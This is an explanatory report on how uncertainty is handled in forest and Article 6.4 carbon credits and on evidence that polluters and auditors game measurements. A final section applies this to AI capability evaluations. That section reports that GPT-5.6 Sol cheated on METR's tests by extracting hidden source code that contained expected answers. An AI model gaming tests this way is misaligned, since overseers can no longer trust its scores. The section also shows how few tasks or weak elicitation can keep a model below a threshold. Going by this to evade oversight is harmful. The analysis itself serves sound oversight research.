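Grassi, Monni and colleagues (2008), in *Applying the conservativeness principle to REDD to deal with the uncertainties of the estimates*, proposed a way to deal with uncertain estimates in REDD (now REDD+), the system of payments to developing countries for reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation. Under the conservativeness principle, a country that cannot produce accurate and complete estimates may still claim reductions, as long as it is more likely to understate them than to overstate them. Under a similar rule already in the Kyoto Protocol, expert reviewers who found a country's emission inventory flawed could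 replace an estimate with a deliberately cautious one.

The principle counts uncertainty against the seller of credits, much as ISO 14253-1 counts it against the supplier of shafts.

Two forest standards quantify the principle, both starting with the half-width of a 90% confidence interval as a percentage of the estimate. If a country estimates that it avoided 1 million tonnes of emissions, and the interval runs from 750,000 to 1.25 million, the half-width is 25%.

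The World Bank's Forest Carbon Partnership Facility (FCPF) withholds a share of credits that rises in steps with the half-width of the confidence interval, measured as a percentage of the estimate. It withholds nothing if the half-width is 15% or less, 4% of the credits if it is up to 30%, 8% up to 60%, 12% up to 100% and 15% above that.

TREES, the standard of a program called Architecture for REDD+ Transactions (ART), uses a continuous formula. *REDD+ Uncertainty Training*, a set of course materials, and *Monte Carlo Simulation Tools for REDD+ Uncertainty Estimates* both give the version 2.0 formula. With HW as the half-width, the share of credits lost is

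0.524417 × HW/1.645006

Dividing by 1.645 converts the half-width to a standard uncertainty. The other constant, 0.524, is the one-sided factor for 70% confidence, so if errors are normal and unbiased, the true reduction has a 70% chance of exceeding the credited amount.

| Half-width of the 90% interval | Credits lost under the FCPF | Credits lost under ART TREES |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 3.2% |
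| 25% | 4% | 8.0% |
| 50% | 8% | 15.9% |
| 80% | 12% | 25.5% |
| 120% | 15% | 38.3% |

The deduction depends heavily on whether a rule uses the uncertainty of total emissions or of the reduction. Suppose a country's emissions from deforestation fell from 10 million tonnes a year to 8 million, and each figure has a half-width of 10%. If the errors are independent, the half-width of the 2 million tonne reduction is 1.28 million, or 64%. The FCPF uses the uncertainty of the reduction and would withhold 12%, while a rule that used the 10% uncertainty of the totals would withhold nothing. The errors are usually not fully independent, because a country tends to use the same figures for carbon per hectare in both periods, and that part of the error largely cancels.

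ART also lets countries leave out the uncertainty of allometric equations, which foresters use to estimate biomass from trunk diameter because they rarely weigh trees. If this uncertainty is 15% and the other sources combine to 20%, the full half-width is 25%, and leaving out the equations' uncertainty lowers the deduction from 8.0% to 6.4%.

### The Paris Agreement Crediting Mechanism

The United Nations runs a crediting system under Article 6.4 of the Paris Agreement. Its basic standard for crediting methods, UNFCCC's *Application of the requirements of Chapter V.B (Methodologies)*, has been in force since 9 October 2024 and requires conservative estimates that account for uncertainty. A second standard, UNFCCC's *Setting the baseline in mechanism methodologies*, requires each method to make overestimated reductions "very unlikely". One example it gives is a larger deduction for higher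 uncertainty, but it does not set a single table of deductions for all projects.

It does have a formula for the baseline, the level of emissions that a project's results are compared with. The method first estimates business-as-usual emissions, the emissions expected without the project. It then lowers that estimate to the bottom of its uncertainty interval, or by 10% of the project's expected emission reduction if that gives a lower figure. A method can propose another approach, but it must account for the minimum discount. The table shows the most credits that two projects could earn if business-as-usual emissions are 100,000 tonnes a year.

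| Project emissions (tonnes) | Uncertainty of business as usual | Reduced baseline (tonnes) | Most credits possible | Share of the estimated reduction lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 5% | 94,000 | 54,000 | 10% |
| 40,000 | 15% | 85,000 | 45,000 | 25% |
| 80,000 | 5% | 95,000 | 15,000 | 25% |
| 80,000 | 15% | 85,000 | 5,000 | 75% |

The first project gains nothing by reducing its uncertainty below 6%, because the 10% minimum then sets the baseline. The second project loses far more for the same uncertainty, because its reduction is small compared with the baseline. The larger loss is sensible, since a reduction of 20,000 tonnes is hard to distinguish from an error of 15,000.

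But the method also calculates a second baseline, adjusted downward to reflect climate goals, and credits projects against the lower of the two. If the second baseline were 80,000 tonnes, the first project could earn 40,000 credits whether its uncertainty was 5% or 15%, so the formula would give the project no reason to measure better.

An older UN draft method for nitric acid plants, which release nitrous oxide, deducted the monitoring equipment's uncertainty from the baseline, according to UNFCCC. With a baseline of 8 kilograms per tonne of acid, project emissions of 1.6 and an uncertainty of 4%, the baseline drops to 7.68 and the plant loses 5% of its credits. At an uncertainty of 2%, it loses 2.5%. UNFCCC's *Twenty-first meeting of the Article 6.4 mechanism Supervisory Body* (2026) records the May adoption of a new method for these plants.

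The mechanism's first method, for landfill gas, offers a choice between direct measurement and conservative default values, according to Carbon Mechanisms. A draft UNFCCC tool took a similar approach to flares, which burn the methane that landfills give off, by assuming that an enclosed flare destroys 90% of the methane unless the operator measures its efficiency continuously. If 1,000 tonnes of methane enter a flare that destroys 98%, an operator who measures earns credit for another 80 tonnes, or 2,240 credits at 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of methane.

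Letting operators choose between measuring and using a default works only if the default is no higher than the efficiency of nearly every flare. The operator of a flare that destroys only 80% of its methane would choose the default and receive 2,800 credits for methane that escaped. Because operators would measure only when they expected to beat the default, it would mainly apply to the flares it overrates.

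### Does better measurement pay?

FCPF's *Standards and Management* records that in 2014 the Carbon Fund's funders were willing to pay up to $5 per tonne. Suppose a country measures a reduction of 1 million tonnes. The next table uses the same price for both standards, although ART credits may sell for more.

| Half-width | Value lost under the FCPF | Value lost under ART TREES |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $400,000 | $797,000 |
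| 25% | $200,000 | $399,000 |
| Gain from halving the uncertainty | $200,000 | $399,000 |

If all the uncertainty came from random sampling, halving it would take four times as many sample plots. A country that already spends $50,000 on its plots would have to spend another $150,000, which pays off under both standards. If it already spends $100,000, the extra $300,000 pays off only under ART. If it already spends $150,000, the extra $450,000 pays off under neither.

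Measuring more plots reduces only part of the uncertainty. Suppose the area of forest lost is uncertain by 20% and the carbon per hectare by 15%, for a total of 25%. Four times as many plots would halve the uncertainty in carbon per hectare, but the total would fall only to 21.4%. The country would gain about $58,000 under ART and nothing under the FCPF, where both totals are in the same band. Because of these bands, a country gains $200,000 by cutting its uncertainty from 31% to 29%, but nothing more by cutting it further to 16%.

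At $5 a tonne, the deduction is probably too small for a modest program to recover the cost of a much better forest survey. But a country that avoids 10 million tonnes would gain ten times as much from the same survey, and a credit price of $20 would quadruple that gain.

### What the deductions protect, and what they miss

The deductions give buyers only limited protection. A program still has a 30% chance of receiving more credits than it earned under ART, and about a 40% chance under the FCPF at a half-width of either 25% or 50%. Neither chance would count as "very unlikely". To reduce the chance to 10% at a half-width of 50%, a standard would have to withhold 39% of the credits.

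Small deductions are easier to defend across many programs. If errors are independent and unbiased, some countries receive too many credits and others too few, and the total is close to the truth even without a deduction. The atmosphere responds to the total, and deducting 8% from every program could make that total very likely to be conservative. A buyer that relies on a single program doesn't get this benefit.

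Critics also object that conservative deductions penalize countries with poor data. Suppose two countries each avoid 1 million tonnes of emissions, the first with a half-width of 20% and the second with 80%. Under ART, the first receives about 936,000 credits and the second 745,000, a difference of $956,000 at $5 a tonne. The second country may have protected its forests just as well but may lack old satellite maps, trained foresters or the money for a survey. It would also have to pay for the survey before it could sell any credits.

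The FCPF limits this burden by withholding at most 15%, but the cap weakens the incentive to reduce uncertainty where data are worst. The UN's basic standard calls for methods that countries can use whatever their scientific infrastructure, and it allows conservative default values where data are missing. Paying for the first survey separately would help more than relaxing the deduction, because the deduction would still protect buyers.

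As under any proof-of-conformity rule, sellers also gain from understating their uncertainty. Under ART, a program with a true half-width of 50% that declares 25% keeps 80,000 more credits per million. A draft revision of UNFCCC's *Setting the baseline in mechanism methodologies* would let methods cover only the most relevant causes of uncertainty and use expert judgment to estimate them. These provisions are practical because some errors have no data behind them, but they make a low estimate hard to disprove.

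In *Practical policy applications of uncertainty analysis for national greenhouse gas inventories* (2007), Gillenwater, Sussman and Cohen considered whether officials could adjust a country's reported emissions for uncertainty before checking them against its climate target. They concluded that the uncertainty estimates would have to be comparable between countries, verifiable and resistant to gaming, and that the existing ones were not, partly because many relied on expert judgment.

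Suppose two countries each report 100 million tonnes against a target of 100 million, and officials add the declared uncertainty to each total. A country that has barely looked into its errors and declares 4% must cut another 4 million tonnes, while one that has investigated thoroughly and declares 12% must cut another 12 million. Gillenwater and colleagues recommended that countries first investigate the causes of uncertainty and use what they learn to improve the inventory. This gives up the financial incentive to reduce uncertainty, but it doesn't penalize countries for reporting what they don't know. For carbon credits, where money already depends on the estimate, an independent check of the uncertainty calculation works better.

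None of these formulas corrects bias. Under the FCPF (2020) guidelines, the uncertainty measure covers only random errors, and countries are to reduce systematic errors as far as practical, then err on the conservative side. Similarly, under the UN baseline standard, methods may leave out a source of emissions only if doing so lowers the credited reduction.

Bias can be much larger than any deduction. Carbon Market Watch (2026), a campaign group, estimated that a project giving households more efficient cookstoves under a UN method called AMS-II.G probably received about 26 times as many credits as it should have. The group noted that this analysis was from the year before and might be out of date. If the estimate is right, withholding 15% of the credits would still leave about 22 for every tonne avoided, and removing the excess would take a deduction of about 96%. Projects using AMS-II.G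 had generated almost 37 million cookstove credits on the voluntary market by May 2026.

Cookstove credits depend on the fraction of saved firewood that would not have grown back, since burning wood that regrows adds little carbon dioxide in the long run. If a project assumes 80% and the truth is 40%, it receives twice as many credits as it should, even if it counts its stoves precisely. In May 2026 the Article 6.4 Supervisory Body adopted a tool with default values for this fraction, and asked its experts to update the uncertainty estimates within three years. Unlike a deduction for uncertainty, a default from a neutral body removes the project's influence over the figure.

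## Evidence on whether the incentive changes behavior

A plant that would gain from imprecise measurement may not seek it. The warning that plants may prefer poor laboratories came without an example, and most of the case for the incentive so far consists of calculations. But economists have measured how polluters, auditors and local governments behave when a measurement determines whether they face a penalty. The most informative of these studies is an experiment in India.

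### Auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plant chooses and pays a private audit firm, which visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's air emissions and waste water, and reports to the state regulator. As formal safeguards, auditors must have science or engineering degrees, be recertified every two years, and audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. They can lose their certificate for inaccurate reports.

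In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for some plants. Before the experiment, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. Most of the plants made textiles, and a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, which suggests that some auditors were not taking all the readings they reported.

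The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose 233 plants for a new audit system and left the other 240 under the old one. Under the new system, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeats, and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

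Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings at plants under the old system, without the auditors' knowledge. Auditors hired by the plants reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit of 150 mg/m3, but 59% were over it in the repeat readings. The auditors' figures also bunched just below the limit, with 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% in the repeat readings.

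Under the old system, auditors wrongly reported about 29% of readings across all pollutants as within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of particulate readings were still in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% of repeat readings. Six months after the last audits, average pollution at the plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower, and the dirtiest plants had cut the most.

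Random error cannot explain the gap between audits and repeat measurements, because it would push readings in both directions. Plants probably did not produce accurate but unusually low readings by running their filters harder on audit days, because plants under both systems knew their dates in advance and the gap nearly closed under one system. Incompetence is also an unlikely cause, because some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year and reported higher pollution at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them.

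The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other, because higher pay without checks would still allow side payments, and auditors who were checked but not randomly assigned would still want a reputation for leniency. About 30% of plants in each group submitted no report in a typical year, but adjusting for this barely changed the results.

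More frequent inspections had much less effect. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a longer report on the project, gives preliminary results for a second experiment that raised government inspections from about two to four a year per plant. Inspectors cited these plants for more violations, but their pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers attribute this to the several steps that still separated an inspection from a penalty. This weakens the argument that repeated testing restrains a plant near its limit, because that argument assumes that a finding has consequences.

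The Gujarat auditors changed the result itself. An auditor who can report 140 for a chimney that emits 200 does not need to inflate the uncertainty. Inflating it becomes more attractive where accreditation and repeat checks make it risky to report false results, because more than one estimate of the same uncertainty can be defensible. The Gujarat checks compared one reading with another, so an auditor who reported accurate readings with inflated uncertainties would have received the full bonus.

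### Pollution when nobody is measuring

Under the US Clean Air Act, many air quality monitors run only one day in six, on a fixed cycle. Using satellite data, Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, found that air quality over these monitors was significantly worse on the days they did not run. The difference came from short-term cuts in pollution on monitored days, and it was largest in high-pollution periods, when a city was most at risk of violating the standard. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments took part. According to the American Economic Association, which published the study, the counties with the largest gaps tended to have a lot of wood product manufacturing and mining. This correlation does not identify any plant that timed its emissions.

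If the monitored days were chosen at random, sampling one day in six would give about 61 readings a year, and their average would be a little uncertain but unbiased. A predictable cycle allows a polluter to bias the average by polluting less on monitored days. Suppose pollution is 12 on five days out of six and 10.8 on the monitored day. The true average is 11.8, but the monitor records 10.8, which is about 8% too low, and more years of sampling would not correct the error.

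In Chinese cities, the people reporting air pollution data had a stake in it. Greenstone, He and colleagues found that reported pollution rose 35% immediately after the central government installed automatic monitors that publish readings in real time, while satellites showed no change in the air. The earlier reports were therefore about a quarter too low. Cities with high pollution were more likely to have underreported.

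Automatic monitors inside chimneys are harder to trust because the plant runs them. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) studied 256 coal power plants in four provinces. On 1 July 2014, the sulfur dioxide limit for existing plants fell from 400 to 200 mg/m3 in most of the country, and to 50 mg/m3 in "key regions" with heavy pollution and large populations. The paper compared the monitors' readings with satellite measurements of sulfur dioxide within 35 km of each plant, using only 35 relatively isolated plants that each had at least half of the generating capacity within that radius.

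| Region | New limit (mg/m3) | Change in monitor readings | Change in satellite readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other regions | 200 | −0.325 | −0.208 |
| Key regions | 50 | −0.509 | +0.004 |

The changes are in logarithms, so −0.325 is a drop of about 28% and −0.509 a drop of about 40%. Where the limit was 200, the satellite data showed much of the improvement that the monitors recorded. Where it was 50, the monitors recorded a bigger improvement, but the satellite data showed none.

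Karplus and colleagues call manipulation plausible but do not claim to have proved it. They tested whether nearby factories or winter heating could have hidden a real improvement from the satellites, but neither explained the gap. They could not rule out that plants had shifted production to dirtier units without monitors. The key-region estimates also rest on only 190 monthly observations. If the satellites had shown the same share of the improvement there as elsewhere, they would have recorded a change of about −0.33. By a rough calculation, the actual estimate falls short of that by about 1.8 standard errors, which is suggestive but could be chance.

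Other evidence on manipulation is mixed. In key regions, plants' reported compliance improved substantially after gaps in the data that lasted 19 days on average, during which the plants said their pollution controls were not working properly. Repairs would produce the same pattern, but satellites should then have detected cleaner air. However, the share of hours in which key-region plants reported meeting their limit fell from 100% to around 50% when the stricter limit took effect. Plants free to invent their data would probably not have reported so many violations, and the researchers conclude that manipulation was far from universal.

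These studies show that people shift results and time their actions when compliance with a limit is at stake. None examines declared uncertainty, so they are only indirect evidence about whether people inflate it.

### Dark uncertainty

The most direct evidence on declared uncertainties suggests that they are usually too small. In *Dark uncertainty*, Thompson and Ellison (2011) compared the uncertainties that laboratories calculate by the standard international approach with how much results vary between laboratories using the same method. The calculated uncertainties were generally much smaller. The missing part is the "dark" uncertainty, which affects the results but is left out of the laboratory's calculation.

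The Analytical Methods Committee's *Dark uncertainty* (2012), which the same two scientists drafted, gives an example in which many laboratories measured the lead in tuna. If their stated uncertainties had been right, their results would have had a standard deviation of 0.031 parts per million. The actual standard deviation was 0.122, about four times as large.

Analysts may underestimate uncertainty partly for technical reasons. In a pesticide test, combining the known errors in weighing, volumes and the instrument might give an uncertainty of 1.5% to 2%, although results from repeated tests of the same material vary by 5% to 15%. The largest errors often come from pesticide that the solvent fails to extract or that breaks down during the test, and these are hard to put into an equation. The committee also suspects a psychological cause. Chemists learn to aim for the smallest possible uncertainty,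 and they tend to estimate it on finely ground, well-mixed samples that are easier to measure than a customer's.

The committee's last cause is the commercial pressure that Campden BRI also describes, from customers who prefer the laboratory with the lowest stated uncertainty.

Certification does not necessarily correct the problem. *A new focus for quality in chemical measurement* describes a laboratory whose accreditation set a maximum uncertainty for certain tests. When the laboratory unknowingly received pairs of identical samples, its results scattered by about twice that maximum. The paper also covers 15 rounds of a large international testing scheme for food laboratories. About 5% of the 1,529 results differed from the accepted value by more than five times the scheme's standard uncertainty. If errors were normally distributed and of the expected size, fewer than one result in a million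 would be that far off.

Under a subtraction rule, understated uncertainty hurts the regulated company. Suppose the authority deducts twice the stated standard uncertainty from the measured result, and a sample is exactly at the limit. The chance of a false finding of a violation should be 2.3%, but it is about 31% if results from different laboratories scatter four times as widely as stated, as they did for the tuna.

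This evidence weighs against the idea that inflated uncertainties are common across laboratories. It is weaker evidence about contractors that mainly do compliance tests, because they face less of that commercial pressure. A laboratory in a comparison exercise also has its reputation at stake, so the tuna results do not show what uncertainty it would declare for a plant near its limit.

Some laboratories also round their uncertainty figures up. Eurofins, a large commercial laboratory company, says it is common to assign conservative values, often in multiples of 5%. A laboratory that rounds up can still understate its uncertainty because of dark uncertainty. For example, if its repeated results scatter by 6%, it might calculate an expanded uncertainty of 12% and declare 15%. But if results from different laboratories scatter by 12%, the realistic figure is 24%.

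### Data that would show inflation

A web search found no study comparing the uncertainties laboratories declare for results near a limit with those they declare for other results. Such a study may exist, since one search can easily miss work in specialist journals or regulators' files.

Regulators that collect stack test reports already have much of the data needed to check whether contractors do this. If a plant's limit is 10, a result of 10.5 passes only if the contractor deducts at least 4.8% for uncertainty. The minimum is 9.1% for a result of 11 and 16.7% for a result of 12. If contractors adjust their uncertainties so that results pass, the declared percentages will rise with the result and cluster just above the minimum needed, much as the Gujarat readings clustered just below the limit. If contractors declare uncertainty honestly, the percentages should be about the same for a result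 of 9.8 as for one of 10.2, since the concentrations are nearly equal.

If declared uncertainties vary by about 5 percentage points from test to test, a study with roughly 100 tests on each side of the limit would usually reveal a 2-point difference between the two sides. It would need more tests if a few contractors did most of them, because each might declare the same figure every time.

A contractor that declares one fixed uncertainty for each method cannot tailor it to a result, so the researcher would also have to check whether plants choose contractors by their declared uncertainty. A plant that has just failed a test might switch to a contractor with a larger declared uncertainty more often than a plant that has just passed. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) uses a comparable test for missing data, checking whether local governments skip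 air monitoring when they expect the air to get worse. To distinguish poor measurement from inflated uncertainty, the researcher could send each contractor disguised identical samples and compare the scatter of its results with the uncertainty it declares.

Changes in the law offer another way to test whether the incentive changes behavior. In the Netherlands, food inspectors have long deducted measurement uncertainty when they check for chemical contaminants. Companies have been allowed to do the same in their own checks only since 1 April 2026, according to RIVM, the Dutch public health institute. A wide uncertainty can now turn a failed batch into a passed one in a company's own tests, which it could not do before. If the incentive changes behavior, the uncertainties in companies' tests for contaminants with a legal limit should rise after that date compared with those in tests for substances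 without one. Poland's 2024 rule, which bases the deduction for many plants on the scatter at calibration, allows a similar comparison of calibration reports from before and after. Either comparison would have to allow for laboratories that raised their figures because they had found their dark uncertainty.

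## Small test sets and weak elicitation in AI capability evaluations

An AI developer that tests its own model is in a similar position to a plant that hires its own stack tester. Many leading companies have committed to test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and their frameworks call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches a capability threshold. Those safeguards cost money and can delay or restrict a release. The developer usually chooses the tasks, how many to use, and how much effort to put into getting the model's best performance. Although nobody deducts uncertainty from the score, using few tasks can shield a model from a finding that it reached the threshold, much as a large deduction shields a plant. Weak elicitation can also shield the model, by lowering the score itself.

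### From a threshold to a verdict

A threshold often describes an ability in words, so the developer needs tasks that stand in for it, such as breaking into a practice computer network or correcting a laboratory protocol. The developer connects the model to tools through a program called a scaffold, limits how many tokens (fragments of text) the model may read and write on each task, and counts the successes. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard proposed by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), calls for developers to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" the ability.

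*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tests a new model. Staff first try the model on a small set of practice tasks, where they choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then run it six times on each task in a larger test set, about 1,000 runs in all, and check whether it cheated or ran out of tokens. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

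The verdict usually also involves judgment. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (the report a developer publishes with a model), Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross its threshold for automated AI research. It reasoned that the model was comparable in research ability to Claude Mythos 5, an earlier model, and was not close to replacing the company's researchers. A fixed pass mark is therefore a simplification, but it shows how much the number of tasks matters.

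### Twenty tasks or four hundred

Suppose the threshold is a 50% success rate on certain tasks, and a new model's true rate is 60%. The developer treats the threshold as crossed only if a model at exactly 50% would have at most a 5% chance of scoring as high as the new model did. Like a subtraction rule, this gives the developer the benefit of the doubt. With 20 tasks, a model at 50% solves 14 or more about 6% of the time and 15 or more about 2% of the time, so the new model must solve at least 15 for the developer to treat the threshold as crossed. A model at 60% does that only 13% of the time.

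| Number of tasks | Successes that show the model is above 50% | Chance of this for a model truly at 60% | Most successes that show the model is below 50% | Chance of this for a model truly at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 13% | 5 | 13% |
| 50 | 32 | 34% | 18 | 34% |
| 100 | 59 | 62% | 41 | 62% |
| 400 | 217 | 99% | 183 | 99% |

A developer whose model has a true success rate of 60% can cut the chance that the model is found to be significantly above the threshold from 99% to 13% by testing it on 20 tasks instead of 400. The developer doesn't have to misreport anything, because "not significantly above the threshold" accurately describes the result.

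The last two columns reverse the burden of proof, so the developer has to show that the model is below the threshold. With 20 tasks, a model with a true success rate of 40% passes only 13% of the time, which gives its developer a strong reason to write more tasks. If the developer instead compares the score with 50% without a margin for uncertainty, a model with a true success rate of 60% scores above the threshold 76% of the time with 20 tasks and 97% with 100.

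For the most dangerous abilities, the threshold may be close to zero, and a developer may want to report that the model failed every task. A model with a true success rate of p fails all n tasks with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 100 failures in 100 tasks, the true rate could still be 3%. After 20 failures in 20 tasks, it could be 14%, and ten independent attempts at that rate would have a 78% chance of at least one success.

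All these figures are for independent tasks. Suppose instead that a set of 100 tasks consists of 20 problems in five variants each, and that results on variants of the same problem have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the score is then 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times as large, so the 100 tasks give about the same precision as 33 independent ones.

Repeating the same tasks adds even less information about how the model would do on other tasks. On tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that an agent based on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If the agent has a 50% chance of success on each attempt at a mixed task, running 20 tasks six times each gives 120 results but only about as much information as 28 independent ones. A developer that reports 120 attempts without the number of tasks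 makes the test look much more informative than it is.

### Wide intervals in METR's time horizons

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures and finds the task length where the curve crosses 50%. To get an interval around this estimate, it repeatedly draws random samples from its tasks and recalculates the horizon. The interval reflects how much the estimate depends on which tasks are in the set.

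| Model | Estimated horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, original tasks | 4.8 | 1.8 to 20.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, larger set of tasks | 4.9 | 2.7 to 10.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 | 3.3 to 13.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 | 5.3 to 60.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 | 8.5 to 55 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating runs left out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
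| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | Over 270 | Not given |

The first row comes from a January note by METR (2026) on the method's limits, whose author had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The next three come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took them from METR's data file in October 2026. Between the first two rows, METR enlarged its test set from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 barely moved, but its interval became much narrower. METR also corrected a statistical error in March, so the extra tasks may not explain all of the narrowing.

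Suppose a developer's framework set a threshold at a time horizon of eight hours. If the developer had to act only when the whole interval was above the threshold, the rule would not cover Claude Opus 4.6, despite its estimate of 12 hours, and would only just cover Claude Mythos Preview. If the developer had to act unless the whole interval was below the threshold, the rule would cover every model in the table, even Claude Opus 4.5, whose estimate is under five hours. Wide intervals do little harm when a model is far from any level of concern. METR found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier model, had a horizon of between 75 and 350 minutes, and judged it a low-risk improvement on its predecessor.

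For GPT-5.6 Sol, the choice of scoring rule mattered more than the number of tasks. In a June report, METR (2026) describes how the model exploited bugs in the test environment, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. METR's standard practice is to count such runs as failures, which gives an interval that starts at five hours. Leaving the runs out gives one that starts at 13 hours. If the developer had to act only when the whole interval was above eight hours, it would have to act only if the runs were left out.

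METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to judge that the model was below OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. This is reasonable, but it means that part of the evidence comes from the company being evaluated. OpenAI's communications and legal teams also had to approve the post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, and it warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

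The intervals also leave out uncertainty about the shape of the curve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that tasks get steadily harder for AI as the logarithm of human time increases. The reanalysis found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

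All the horizons in the table predate METR's latest update, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The title adds that they "are getting harder to measure". METR had already warned in May that its values above 16 hours were unreliable. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

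### A laboratory trial with few successes

Some thresholds concern what a model enables a person to do, so testing them requires human participants. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public laboratory trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that model producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

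Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core tasks. The difference was not statistically significant, but the 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI either greatly lowering or greatly raising the success rate. When the researchers later pooled the results of all five tasks, they estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

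If a developer's threshold were a doubling of novices' success, the trial would not show whether the models had reached it. The developer could cite the trial as reassurance if it had to act only on proof that the models had crossed the threshold, but not if it had to show that they hadn't.

The researchers expected success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, and calculated that a trial with about 75 people per group would have a 90% chance of detecting that difference. But the tasks proved much harder than experts had predicted, so at the internet group's success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. By a standard approximation, an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 250 people per group, each attending up to 39 sessions of four hours.

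A more detailed measure can provide more information from the same participants. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps and found that a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. Using a model, they estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

Elicitation was also a problem, because participants had to get useful answers out of the models themselves after four hours of training. Some hardly used the models, and 40% never uploaded an image for analysis. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so it is unclear whether extra practice would have helped. The study used models from mid-2025. The researchers warn that their result may not be a suitable worst-case estimate.

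### Elicitation lowers the score, and no interval shows it

Adding tasks or participants reduces noise but doesn't correct the bias from weak elicitation, which is like that of a stack test method that underestimates emissions. Suppose a model solves 60% of the tasks with good tools and a generous token limit but only 40% with the developer's basic setup. Even if the developer must prove that the model scores below 50%, a 400-task test with the basic setup would wrongly support that claim 99% of the time, and the large test set would make the wrong conclusion more convincing.

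Recent measurements show how large the effect can be. *Claw-Eval* (2026) gives results for AI agents on 161 general tasks at different reasoning settings, which control how much a model works through a problem before it answers. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) raised the token limits on several public benchmarks above their usual level. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports on the institute's own hacking tasks.

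| Test | Change in the setup | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| *Claw-Eval*, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low to high reasoning | 32.3% to 55.9% |
| *Claw-Eval*, GPT-5.4 | Low to high reasoning | 57.8% to 60.2% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million tokens | 11.7 points higher on average |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million tokens | 11.9 points higher on average |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million to 30 million tokens | 0.3 points higher on average |
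| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 to 10 million tokens | 0.3 points higher on average |
| AISI's hacking tasks, leading models | 2.5 million to 50 million tokens | 80% time horizon from about 2 hours to 14 |

At the low setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 52 of the 161 tasks. Treating the tasks as independent, a developer would conclude with well over 99.9% confidence that its true pass rate was below 50%. At the high setting, it passed 90. GPT-5.4's score hardly changed, so an outsider cannot apply a standard correction to every model. The FrontierMath gain is imprecise because it comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

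Token limits matter most on long tasks, because models need more tokens for tasks that take people longer. In an earlier study with the company Irregular, described in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the limit raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

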